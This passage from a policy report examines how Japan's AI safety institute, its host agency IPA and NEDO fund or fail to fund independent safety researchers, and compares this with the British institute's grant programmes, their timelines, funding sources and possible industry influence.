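Consortium members in Japan, South Korea and the United States therefore do not appear to have been paid for joining. The evidence is firmest for the United States, where the law forbids such payments, and for J-AISI's task force, where IPA stated in the tender that members would not be paid. In South Korea, members might have won separate research contracts that the report of the opening ceremony would not have covered. Independent researchers outside these consortia are missing out on information and contacts more than on money.

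The American consortium was probably also the least exclusive because of its size. An institute can hardly give each of 200 members a private hint about its next contract. Companies are more likely to learn what the institute wants in a task force of 11 that meets every month.

### How NEDO chose its safety researchers

The largest known award for AI safety research in Japan in 2025 came from NEDO rather than J-AISI. In February 2025 NEDO invited proposals for commissioned research on strengthening AI safety, offering about ¥1.4 billion for one year. This was more than four times the funding gap that Koskinen estimates for Japan's safety groups. The money came from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, which also included ¥380 million for J-AISI.

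A METI chart from January 2025 shows the project's planned funding going from the Cabinet Office through METI to NEDO, and then by open call to lead researchers, described as "companies and others". The lead researchers could pass some of it on to universities, national laboratories and other companies. This plan is more generous to universities than the one in the later chart for J-AISI's own budget, though neither chart shows non-profits.

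NEDO's rules did not exclude non-profits. Its briefing for applicants says that companies, universities and similar bodies could apply alone or together, and it sets conditions for public-interest corporations, a type of non-profit. But those conditions are written for corporations that represent companies, because the participating companies had to be able to turn the results into products.

Other requirements would have caused a small group more trouble:

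- Applicants had to propose the whole project. It included developing evaluation methods, testing them on at least five AI products or services for daily life, writing a guideline and contributing to international standards.
- They needed a record of research in the field, a sound financial base and a research site in Japan.
- They had to submit accounts for the past three years.
- They had about a month, from 14 February to 17 March.

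A group that was very good at testing language models could not apply to do only the testing, but it could have joined a larger bid. NEDO was fairly flexible about how applicants divided the work. It told one questioner that their team did not need a company with suitable products, since they could test products already on sale.

NEDO's assessors also considered whether applicants had arrangements for working with J-AISI. When someone asked how the cooperation would work, NEDO replied that this was not yet clear. An existing partner such as AIST could explain how it would work with J-AISI much more easily than a newcomer could.

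The recipients are the national laboratory AIST and two start-ups, Citadel AI and Corpy. This supports the claim that NEDO's commissions suit companies and consortia, but the companies need not be big. The start-ups won by partnering with AIST, and a non-profit might be able to do the same if it had financial accounts to show and a partner willing to take the lead.

AIST may also have known what the government wanted before the call opened, but the evidence is weak. In August 2024, it registered two projects with J-AISI that closely match the first two parts of NEDO's call. But it updated both entries in September 2025, after it had won, so the wording may be similar only because AIST was describing its new contract.

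NEDO's newer calls add an administrative step. NEDO took applications for a 2026 competition on methods of training AI through a government website that requires a business account, which can take more than two weeks to obtain (NEDO, 2026). Applicants whose legal form makes them ineligible for an account could ask NEDO before the deadline what to do. This is a nuisance for a small group, but much less of an obstacle than having to propose an entire ¥1.4 billion project.

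### GENIAC pays for building models

METI and NEDO have run GENIAC, a programme to strengthen Japan's generative AI industry, since February 2024. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025), a METI official's presentation, lists the programme's three kinds of support: help obtaining computing power, help working with organisations that hold data, and events where developers can meet.

The computing support is for developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. A non-profit that tests other people's models does not build foundation models, and a theorist may not need much computing at all. Japan's independent safety researchers could therefore get nothing from the subsidies even if METI treated all applicants fairly, whatever their legal status.

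GENIAC's prize contest is a better match. According to a flyer from NEDO (2026), the contest has ¥800 million in prizes, and one of its themes is finding safety risks in generative AI and developing ways to reduce them. That theme's top three prizes are ¥70 million, ¥50 million and ¥30 million. At Koskinen's estimate of about ¥9.4 million a year per researcher, the first prize would pay for seven researchers for a year.

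But entrants have to develop and demonstrate their work before they can win anything. A researcher who spends a year on an entry would need about a one-in-three chance of winning third prize to break even on average. A company with other income can take that gamble, and may be able to sell the result even if it loses, but someone without savings can't. The contest therefore has the same drawback as payment in arrears, and entrants also risk never being paid.

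### How unpaid work can lead to contracts

Suppose J-AISI wants to buy a dataset for testing AI agents. At autumn meetings, task force members explain that existing datasets do not fit their business, and one suggests a format that its own software already uses. In spring, IPA publishes a tender that asks for something similar. That member already has a design and staff who understand the problem, and it may also be able to cite earlier work for IPA in its bid. An outsider first sees the specification when the tender is published and has about four weeks to respond.

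Nobody in this example has broken a rule, and IPA may well choose the best bid. The member has an advantage because it knows what the client needs, helped shape the specification, and can show that it has delivered before.

In Japan, the clearest sign of this involves a contractor, Mitsubishi Research Institute, which ran the task force in fiscal 2025 and then won the March 2026 tender to run it again. IPA told bidders in its specification to build on the previous year's task force, but said it would give the details to the winner. Mitsubishi Research Institute already had those details, while any rival had to price the work without them.

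Rivals could get some information about the task force's work. About 100 people attended a public meeting on it in February 2026, in person or online, although the meeting took place at Mitsubishi Research Institute's offices. J-AISI's English summary of the year's discussions is dated 15 April, five days before bids were due, which would have been very late for a competitor still trying to understand the job.

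Members also help decide what the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) builds. According to the institute's summary, the task force worked out objectives and requirements for the testing tools and will help set priorities and draw up a roadmap. Possible improvements include more ready-made datasets for particular uses and the option of having several AI models judge the same answer. Some members sell related products. Citadel AI, for example, sells a tool for testing and monitoring AI systems, which gives it both useful experience and a commercial interest in what the free public tool can do.

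It is less clear whether this has influenced a purchase. The task force had only begun to discuss detailed functions by the end of fiscal 2025, and no known tender copies a member's proposal. Publishing the summary also helped outsiders. Most of J-AISI's orders for 2026 were not due to open before July, so a non-profit that read the summary in April would have had at least two months to prepare for those.

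A bidder's track record counts. In the February 2026 tender for running the working group, 95 of the 344 available points were for the experience and abilities of the bidder and its staff, including up to ten for having run a similar group with both public and private members. Bidders also had to suggest who might lead a new subgroup, which is easier for a firm that already knows the members.

NEC, a task force member with a J-AISI contract, has a record of this kind. An IPA notice shows that it had already won a ¥161 million contract in June 2024 to help run a training environment for industrial cybersecurity. That work was unrelated to AI safety, but it gave NEC a completed job for the same client. NEC is also a large technology company, and it might have won the J-AISI contract without the earlier work or its place on the task force.

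Some of the same companies also advise the government at a higher level. Employees of Fujitsu, NEC and NTT sat on a 2024 Cabinet Office panel on AI policy, and Murakami was its deputy chair. Academics, lawyers and a consumer association also had seats, but no AI safety non-profit did. The panel did not write J-AISI's tenders, so its membership is evidence that the companies and the government know each other, but not that the tenders favoured those companies.

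Two of the known awards do not fit well with the theory that task force membership helps companies win them. Citadel AI won its NEDO commission in spring 2025, about six months before the task force began, so membership cannot have been the reason. Corpy won a share of the same commission without being one of the task force's named members. Showing that membership matters would require comparing how often members and similar non-members win J-AISI's tenders, but J-AISI has so far awarded too few contracts for that.

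### What companies have that an institute needs

J-AISI has good reasons to work with companies. It cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and it needs more than published papers to learn how a hospital uses AI. Its annual report notes that the British and American institutes evaluate models with private companies, and argues that Japan needs to explore similar cooperation. J-AISI also finds it hard to recruit, partly because public-sector pay is limited, while companies such as NEC and Fujitsu already employ engineers who can test a tool and report its faults.

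Advice from industry partners is often useful. Task force members told J-AISI that without clear pass marks, their staff lacked the confidence to make decisions about generative AI. They also said managers struggled to justify spending on safety because the return was hard to measure. A researcher working alone would probably not have noticed either problem. Asking companies to contribute for free also saves public money, and it would be strange to build a tool for businesses without consulting any.

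But companies also have their own idea of a good test. The task force wanted J-AISI to present safety as a way to speed up AI adoption, and it hoped companies could use test results to show they had taken reasonable care. These aims are sensible for companies that sell or use AI, but they also give the task force's members a reason to prefer tests that a well-run product can pass. A researcher with nothing to sell would be more likely to ask what the tests miss.

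How much J-AISI needs companies also depends on the research. Only a developer can give it access to an unreleased model, and only hospitals and their suppliers can explain how a discharge summary is written. But anyone with enough computing power can study a model whose developer has published its parameters. The task force considered tests that examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, and noted that they would be technically difficult and expensive. If J-AISI paid them, independent researchers could work on such tests using published models, without confidential data or a seat on the task force.

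## Host agencies, layers of control and too few staff

J-AISI's director could not sign a contract to pay an independent researcher. IPA would have to sign it under its own rules, and its finance department would have to send the money. Before that, the director would need several other bodies to agree and someone with time to do the paperwork.

### An institute without a legal existence of its own

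J-AISI is not a legal person, so unlike a company, a charity or an agency such as IPA, it cannot sign contracts, employ people, own property or go to court in its own name. Its annual report describes it as a "virtual organization". Its secretariat is within IPA, and the Cabinet Office's count of 31 staff includes people who also have jobs at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. J-AISI has a director and a work plan, but IPA holds its money and signs its contracts.

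The governing Liberal Democratic Party's white paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) is slightly more positive. It says that Japan's 2025 AI Act gave the institute's establishment a legal basis. But legal recognition does not necessarily make an institute a legal person, and J-AISI still called itself virtual in March 2026, seven months after the Act took full effect.

Many institutes are not separate legal entities. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry, and the US centre is part of NIST. Those two each have one parent organisation, but J-AISI has staff from several employers and takes instructions from several ministries.

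J-AISI says in its own annual report that it has to work under different organisations' rules for handling information and that its governance has many layers, "making it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". A grant scheme could run into both problems. For example, if one reviewer worked mainly for RIKEN and another for IPA, J-AISI might first have to decide whose computers could store the applicants' unpublished ideas.

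The same report presents J-AISI's place inside a government agency as an advantage, because it lets the institute promote national policy directly. Being close to ministries helps J-AISI get guidelines adopted, but it also gives more officials a reason to comment on its plans.

### Who would have to approve a grant scheme

The Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 overview shows two bodies above the secretariat. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by J-AISI's director assesses the institute's projects. The council includes 12 ministries and agencies, among them those for agriculture, health, transport and defence. IPA answers to METI and the Digital Agency.

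J-AISI is not known to have proposed a grant scheme, so the table's list of who would have to agree to one is an inference from what each body normally decides. The table lists grants separately from commissioned research, which IPA can already buy.

| Body | What it controls | Commissioned research | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | J-AISI's projects | Yes | Yes |
| IPA | Contracts, staff and payments | Yes | Yes |
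| METI and the Digital Agency | IPA's goals and plan; METI also set targets for the extra money | Only if the goals, plan or targets had to change | Yes |
| Council led by the Cabinet Office | Government policy on AI safety | Probably not for a small call | Probably |
| Parliament | IPA's legal tasks | No | Apparently yes |

Commissioned research is easier to set up than a grant scheme. A small call that fitted METI's targets might need approval only from the steering committee and IPA. A grant scheme could need approval from everyone in the table, and any of them could delay it without formally rejecting it.

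Suppose the steering committee, the council, IPA, METI and the Digital Agency each took six weeks to consider the scheme. That would take 30 weeks if they did it one after another, almost half of the 15 months METI allowed for its whole plan, or six weeks if they all did it at once. Either way, Parliament would then still have to change the law.

The government can move quickly. In the five weeks between 3 March and 7 April 2026, the Cabinet Office held two meetings of a working group on AI policy, consulted four national research institutes, met twice with the ministries involved in J-AISI and produced its draft plan for strengthening the institute. But the prime minister had personally ordered that J-AISI be strengthened, and a small research call would not have the same backing.

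Having so many bodies also did not guarantee a place to discuss problems. During the March consultations, one commenter worried that there was no forum for deciding Japan's position on international cooperation, and another wanted regular meetings where the partner laboratories could speak frankly.

IPA has other priorities too. It came under the Digital Agency's joint supervision in April 2025 and gained new cybersecurity work that May and the job of investing in chips and AI that August. In an IPA presentation from May 2026, the executive in charge of management planning warned that a growing organisation can split into silos, with scattered staff and budgets and unclear priorities. IPA had created executive officers and a central planning office in July 2025 to prevent this. These changes may help J-AISI get decisions, but its proposals still have to compete for attention with chip investments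 and cyberattacks. (IPA has also changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency, as IPA explains in its overview, so newer documents may appear to describe a different host.)

### ¥280 million for each member of staff

Dividing the ¥8.8 billion supplementary budget by 31 staff gives about ¥280 million ($1.8 million) each. J-AISI therefore looks either extremely well funded or extremely understaffed, but the result depends heavily on which budget and staff count are used. The table uses the Cabinet Office's figures and exchange rates, except for the expected staff of 60, which is a target.

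| Institute | Money | People | Yen per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | ¥380 million | 31 | 12 million |
| J-AISI, fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | ¥8.8 billion | 31 | 284 million |
| J-AISI, same budget after planned hiring | ¥8.8 billion | 60 | 147 million |
| UK AISI, all staff | £100 million (¥20 billion) | 200 | 100 million |
| UK AISI, specialists only | £100 million (¥20 billion) | 90 | 222 million |
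| US centre | $10 million (¥1.5 billion) | 30 | 50 million |

J-AISI's funding per staff member rises from ¥12 million to ¥284 million with no change in staff. The British figure is especially misleading because it divides the institute's 2023 start-up money by its staff in September 2025. The American figure is better because both numbers date from 2024, but it doesn't reflect the centre today.

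Staff counts are no more reliable. J-AISI's annual report from March 2026 puts the US centre at about 60 people. Six months later, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) put American safety evaluation staff at 34, British at 200 and South Korean at six. The six South Koreans carry out technical evaluations, but the British 200 looks like UK AISI's whole workforce, of whom the Cabinet Office counted only about 90 as specialists. South Korea's institute is certainly small, but a like-for-like count would probably put Britain's at less than 33 times its size.

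J-AISI's staff of 31 also includes part-time workers. If half of the 31 spent only half their time on J-AISI, it would have the equivalent of about 23 full-time staff and ¥380 million for each.

Even accurate figures for spending per employee would need to be compared with care, because some institutes rely more on contractors than others. Suppose two institutes each spend 100 million on testing tools. One hires 100 engineers to build them, so it spends 1 million per employee. The other hires ten officials to buy them from companies, so it spends 10 million per employee. The second figure is ten times higher only because the institute has fewer employees. J-AISI is closer to the second institute, since METI planned for contractors to do most of the work, while UK AISI does much of its testing itself.

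The ¥280 million is more useful as a rough measure of how much spending each person has to arrange or supervise, and at that level large orders are attractive. IPA's June forecast listed eight orders for J-AISI. If they used even half of the ¥8.8 billion, they would average ¥550 million, about 15 times Mitsubishi Research Institute's contract in May. The real average could be much lower, because the forecast is incomplete and J-AISI may have committed some of the money earlier. But 31 people would struggle to spend the whole sum in awards of ¥3 million.

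### How much work a grant round takes

Koskinen's contacts told him that J-AISI's staff had no time to fund outside groups. To check roughly whether that is plausible, suppose a J-AISI funding call drew 800 applications, about as many as one British round did. If two reviewers each spent two hours on every application, the first reading would take 3,200 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person at 1,600 hours a year.

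The rest of the round would take even longer. Only the number of applications in the table comes from a real grant round. The other figures are assumptions, including the 60 one-year awards with monthly payments.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 15 minutes for each of 800 applications | 200 |
| First reading | 800 applications, two reviewers, two hours each | 3,200 |
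| Second stage | 100 full proposals, three reviewers, five hours each | 1,500 |
| Background checks | 60 winners, ten hours each | 600 |
| Agreements | 60 winners, 20 hours each | 1,200 |
| Payments and monitoring | 60 winners, 12 claims each, two hours a claim | 1,440 |
| Total | | 8,140 |

That is about five working years, or a sixth of a year's work for 31 full-time staff. If each award paid for one researcher at Koskinen's price, the round would distribute about ¥560 million. If the staff running the round cost the same as those researchers, they would add about ¥48 million, or 8.5% of the money awarded. That cost would be bearable, and finding the staff would be harder.

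The reading comes all at once, which makes this worse. To finish the first reading in eight weeks, J-AISI would need ten people working 40 hours a week on nothing else. They would have to understand the research, so they would mostly be the people who write J-AISI's guides and develop its tests.

J-AISI could reduce the work by screening applications before full review. If one person spent ten minutes on each application and rejected half as ineligible or off topic, the first stage would take about 1,730 hours instead of 3,200. Outside reviewers could do much of the reading, although someone would have to recruit them and check for conflicts of interest. In a field as small as Japan's, many qualified reviewers would know the applicants.

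A Japanese round might also be much smaller. Koskinen counts about ten groups that need money, so a call limited to Japan might attract 40 applications and make ten awards. Under the same assumptions but with no second stage, running the call would take about 710 hours, less than half of one person's working year. Writing the rules for the first time could easily double that, but one full-time employee could probably still manage with help from a few reviewers.

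The staff shortage is therefore a good explanation for why J-AISI has not run a worldwide competition like Britain's, but a much weaker one for why it has issued no funding call at all.

### The plan to make J-AISI bigger

On 19 December 2025 a Liberal Democratic Party committee called for J-AISI to become the body that AI developers around the world ask to test their most advanced models before release. To get there, it wanted:

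- a staff of 60 as soon as possible, with UK AISI as the benchmark;
- secondees from every ministry, and several from those that deal with digital policy;
- freedom for J-AISI to hire experts on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants;
- joint charge of J-AISI for the Cabinet Office, with stable operating grants from both it and METI.

The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain, and to find them across government, industry and universities. Under the Cabinet Office's April roadmap, J-AISI would grow to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the prime minister's target.

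Ministries were to lend J-AISI 13 people, a number that was still under discussion in April. Five would work on data quality, certification and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance. Three would deal with security, one with foreign institutes and one with a survey of how people use AI. The other three would run the organisation. Their duties would include planning, accounting, contracts, personnel, internal rules and negotiations with ministries and companies.

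In theory, those three could make a grant round possible. The checks, agreements and payments in the 800-application example would take 3,240 hours, about two-thirds of their combined working year, which would leave only a third for everything else on the list. None of the 13 posts was for funding outside research.

The Cabinet Office also expected secondees to stay for only one or two years, so an official who arrived in July 2026 could leave by July 2027, before a researcher on a three-year award had finished submitting claims. J-AISI would need permanent staff or very good records to avoid starting again with each new official.

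If all 13 arrived and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people, 16 short of 60. It was looking mainly for researchers and engineers, which makes sense for an institute that cannot yet do its own testing. But this adds people who need contracts and equipment, and few who can arrange them.

J-AISI depends on its host for its pay rules, so it cannot raise salaries on its own to attract scarce AI experts. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office told METI and IPA to rewrite the pay system and operating rules so that J-AISI could offer high, flexible salaries.

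Giving the Cabinet Office joint charge of IPA would take even longer because it requires a change in the law. The office already leads AI policy and could provide regular money, but IPA would then have three supervisors instead of two. The reform might make J-AISI's funding more secure but its decisions slower, unless the ministries agreed that one of them could approve J-AISI's plans for all three.

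These efforts had led to some reorganisation by December 2026, but there was little evidence of the larger changes. J-AISI went from six teams in March to three in July, one each for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The July overview still lists METI and the Digital Agency, but not the Cabinet Office, as the bodies in charge of IPA. The latest public staff count is from March, when J-AISI had about 30 people, and it is unclear how many secondees arrived or whether IPA has changed its pay rules.

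J-AISI's funding is also unsettled. In its August 2026 budget request for fiscal 2027, the Cabinet Office asked for ¥100.9 billion for a new programme on AI for particular industries. The programme includes assessing the safety and risks of high-performance AI, but the request lists no separate amount for that work. A smaller item of ¥449 million covers, among other things, reviewing the AI Act and related arrangements and building a structure to promote AI policy. The request's science and technology section has no line for an operating grant to J-AISI. METI could still provide one, or the government could fund J-AISI through the larger programme, but neither would be the dependable Cabinet Office grant that the party committee wanted.

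### What a host agency provides

The best argument for keeping J-AISI inside IPA is that IPA already has accountants, lawyers, a payroll and the legal power to sign contracts. J-AISI opened in February 2024, two months after then Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for it. The government could hardly have passed a law, set up a new agency and hired a finance department in that time.

Germany made a similar choice in 2026. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an institute, and a spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that a first team was at work. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute began as a "virtual institution" using staff and expertise from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network agency. Its permanent legal form and financial flexibility were still undecided,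 and the paper suggests that it could become a limited company owned by the federal government. An institute that starts inside a host therefore does not have to stay there, although the German one is too new to show how easily it can leave.

IPA's contracting staff are also quite fast. On 26 May, PwC Consulting received a ¥106 million contract to test a platform for recycling information, less than eight weeks after IPA advertised the work on 1 April (IPA, 2026). Other competitive contracts awarded that month took seven or eight weeks. A new agency would be unlikely to match that in its first year. But these purchases had clear specifications, and choosing between research ideas would probably take longer.

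At its current size, J-AISI would need a large share of its staff for administration if it became a separate agency. Eight people handling accounts, contracts, personnel and legal work would make up a quarter of a staff of 31. An agency of 200 might need three times as many, but they would be only 12% of its staff. A separate agency could therefore make sense if J-AISI ever approached the prime minister's target, but would make much less sense before then.

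But a host can lend only the powers it has, and IPA apparently has no power to award research grants. Even if a host has an accounts department, its staff may not have time to handle 60 small awards. A new agency would have the same problems if its founding law didn't authorize grants or its first budget didn't fund the staff to run them.

An institute can fund outside researchers without being a separate legal entity if its parent has the power to make grants, as UK AISI does. According to J-AISI's annual report, Britain put its institute inside a ministry to bring policy and technical decisions together. The researchers J-AISI does not fund would probably gain more from a change in IPA's powers and two or three staff to run a funding call than from J-AISI becoming a separate legal entity.

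## How Britain's institute came to make grants

By February 2026 UK AISI had announced 80 awards to outside researchers, 20 under its first grant programme and 60 under its third. J-AISI is not known to have made any. UK AISI's much larger size was an advantage, but it also borrowed most of what it needed for its first awards from other parts of government.

### What UK AISI could borrow

UK AISI is part of the science ministry, DSIT, so it could rely on the ministry's long-standing power to support research. It could also use government systems for taking applications and signing grant agreements.

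For the first programme, UK AISI left most of the administration to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Two parts of UKRI, the engineering and physical sciences council (EPSRC) and the business funder Innovate UK, ran the peer review and award process, as UK AISI told applicants. UK AISI made the final choice of projects. *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners, reported more than 150 outside reviewers. If each spent one day reviewing, they did more than 150 days of work that UK AISI's staff did not have to do.

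UK AISI also had a use for the research. Its staff tested AI models but did not study how hospitals, banks and other parts of society could cope with those models, and it wanted grant recipients to do that.

UK AISI's researchers had a larger role in the two later programmes. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor", who helped to improve the proposal but did not sit on the final assessment panel. Sponsoring proposals takes a lot of expert time. At two days each, the 101 proposals shortlisted for the third programme would have taken about 200 days, enough to occupy ten sponsors almost full-time for the four weeks the timetable allowed. UK AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, while J-AISI has a total staff of about 30.

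### The systemic safety grants

UK AISI announced its first programme in May 2024 and was taking applications by October. The government initially committed £4 million, which was to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Each project could receive up to £200,000 for 12 months.

More than 300 applications arrived. Reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and UK AISI funded 20, or about one in 15 of all applications. Twenty awards of £200,000 would cost £4 million, so the first phase may have used up the initial sum.

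UK AISI told applicants that it might choose part of the shortlist at random. A partial lottery can help unknown groups, because reviewers who cannot decide between two similar proposals may otherwise pick the one from the better-known group. It is unclear whether UK AISI used a lottery.

The AI Security Institute had listed the winners on its website by late April 2025, within about six months of the closing date. The winners may have heard much sooner, and it is unclear when they received their first payments.

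From the start, UK AISI said it would later invite bids for "more substantial proposals". In October 2024 it told applicants it would release more information about this second phase later. No second phase is known to have opened by December 2026, and it is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million.

UK AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to try its third programme, though it covers a different subject. A team at Leeds that won a systemic grant to study AI agents in telecoms networks, for example, might have to change its research considerably to qualify.

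### The Challenge Fund

UK AISI launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for research on problems such as AI misuse and attacks on a model's safeguards. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, enough to fund between 25 and 100 projects. It is unclear how many it funded.

This time UK AISI handled the applications itself and promised quick answers. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported that the institute would decide within 12 weeks of submission. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gave a slightly faster timetable: two to four weeks for a first answer, about two weeks to write the full application and up to four weeks for the decision.

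The fund closed on 1 August 2025, so the last applicants should have heard by late October. But the notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives 1 April 2026 as the start date. If projects started then, and UK AISI paid monthly in arrears as planned, winners would have received their first payments in May 2026, about nine months after the fund closed. The notice is weak evidence because it contains mistakes, and those who applied in March 2025 may have started much earlier.

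UKAuthority described the awards as the fund's first round, but no second round is known to have taken place.

### The Alignment Project

The third programme, the Alignment Project, was much bigger. UK AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

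The Alignment Project's £15 million, or about $20 million, was a significant sum for such a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. Transformer also noted that the British agency ARIA had a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. A government can therefore spend heavily on outside safety research without sending the money through its safety institute.

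The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and, on 20 February 2026, announced 60 awards to winners in eight countries.

About one in 13 applicants succeeded, which is close to the rate for the systemic grants. But UK AISI rejected more applicants at the first stage, when they had written only a short outline. Of those who wrote a full proposal, 59% won a grant, compared with 24% of the shortlist in the systemic programme. Early rejection saves a small group weeks of work on a detailed budget.

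The round also took longer than planned. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI aimed to give first-stage results a week later and final decisions between 5 and 19 November. It announced the awards three months later, more than five months after the deadline. It may have told the winners privately before then.

Winners had two weeks to sign an agreement and were expected to start within another two weeks. UK AISI then paid monthly in arrears. On the original timetable, the first payments could have arrived in January 2026, four months after the deadline. If the agreements went out only when UK AISI announced the awards, the first payments probably arrived in late April or May.

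| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2024; open by October | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money promised | £4 million, rising to £8.5 million | £5 million | £15 million, later £27 million |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months | Over 800 |
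| Projects funded | 20 | Unclear | 60 |
| Closing date to award | Up to about 6 months | Under 3 months promised; actual time unclear | 5 months to the announcement |
| Closing date to first payment | Unclear | About 9 months, if the advertised start date is right | Between 4 and 8 months |

### Where the £27 million came from

UK AISI announced six new partners and another £12 million along with the awards, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. The other new partners were Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, and three private funders: the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. UK AISI did not say how much each of these five gave. If the new partners supplied all of the extra money, the five gave £6.4 million between them.

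The original £15 million is harder to divide among its backers. They included three British public bodies (UK AISI itself, UKRI and ARIA), the Canadian institute, Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Greenberg reported in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. It is not clear whether the £15 million included those credits.

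The available figures therefore give only an upper limit on the British state's share. If the new partners supplied the whole £12 million, British public bodies gave at most £15 million, or 56% of the total. If the first £15 million included all of the AWS credits, that limit falls to £10 million, or 37%. In either case the true share must be lower, because the other original backers also contributed.

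| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft, Australia and three private funders | £6.4 million, if the new partners supplied all the new money |
| AWS | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| British public bodies, Canada, Anthropic and other original backers | £10 million to £15 million |

The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grant funding as part of its own work, but not all of that money came from British taxpayers.

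The £27 million was also never a single pot of cash. Winning companies could receive investment in return for shares, and some of the partners are investors. Grant agreements are between the recipient and whichever funders pay for the project. Canada's money, for example, went to four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). So although the average across 60 projects is £450,000, a typical winner may have received much less in cash. The Canadian teams got C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year.

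This arrangement saved the partners a lot of work, because a small foreign institute could join the competition, leave the sorting of applications to UK AISI, and then fund a few projects that suited it.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK government promised, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open that summer. The project's website still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI had replaced it with a statement that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run "further academic grant programs".

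UK AISI gave no reason on the website, but the money may have run out. In February the government said the £27 million was available for research. By August, UK AISI said more than £27 million had already been awarded in the first round. If the money had run out, a second round would have needed new funding.

The change was bad for anyone who had planned around the summer date. A researcher who missed the September 2025 deadline might have kept a part-time job for most of a year so they could apply again. The word "academic" is also a little worrying for non-profits and independent researchers, although UK AISI may have meant only that the grants would be for research.

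UK AISI promised a second round for at least two of its three programmes, but none of the three is known to have had one. It has kept funding outside researchers, but a group that wins an award cannot count on a chance to apply to the same programme again.

### How much of UK AISI's budget reaches outsiders

The government allocated £240 million to UK AISI in its 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so this is roughly £60 million to £80 million a year.

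Calculating the exact pass-through share would require a list of payments to researchers from DSIT's accounts. The programme announcements give only the sums on offer, so they allow only a rough estimate. The table assumes that UK AISI spends £70 million a year and awards the whole Challenge Fund, and that the grants are paid over three years, from spring 2025 to spring 2028. The low figure for the Alignment Project is a guess, and the high figure is the ceiling for all British public bodies.

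| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £4 million | £4 million |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £5 million |
| British public money in the Alignment Project | £5 million | £15 million |
| Total | £14 million | £24 million |
| Share of a £210 million budget | 7% | 11% |

Even the low estimate could be too high. Some winners will claim less than they were offered, and the Challenge Fund may have made fewer awards than it could afford. UKRI and ARIA have their own budgets, so their contributions to the Alignment Project should not count as UK AISI's spending. But the estimate leaves out any research that UK AISI buys under contract.

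The three programmes together offered £36 million, about half of UK AISI's budget for one year, but that sum includes other funders' money and is paid out over several years.

Even the low estimate of 7% is nearly twice the share of J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion that would close Koskinen's funding gap for a year.

### The extra £120 million

When HM Treasury announced UK AISI's extra £120 million in October 2026, it did not reserve any for outside researchers or say how many years the money had to last.

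The Treasury was more specific elsewhere in the same package. Its £60 million plan for national cyber defences reserves £25 million for outside applicants, through a challenge fund for British AI and security innovators.

UK AISI could still choose to spend some of the money on outside grants. If it passed on the same 7% to 11% as before, outside researchers would get roughly £8 million to £14 million, enough for another round about the size of the British contribution to the first. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have announced such a plan.

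### Companies that help pay for research on AI

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon all have a commercial interest in what alignment researchers find. A company might prefer to pay for work that makes its products look manageable, and a researcher who hopes for another grant might avoid embarrassing a funder.

The rules leave some room for influence. Each funder in the Alignment Project may score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI also told applicants that restrictions on publishing results would depend on the type of project and its funder. Two members of the Alignment Project's advisory board have ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

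Computing credits could have a subtler effect. Transformer reported that both Anthropic and AWS were providing computing resources. A team with free access to one company's models will probably run more of its experiments on them, even if nobody intends it to.

OpenAI says its money will not influence which projects are chosen and will only increase the number of approved teams that can receive support, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing supports this for the first round, because UK AISI announced OpenAI's contribution on the same day as the awards, three months after it had planned to finish choosing them. But OpenAI could have joined privately before then, and its promise does not cover the other companies.

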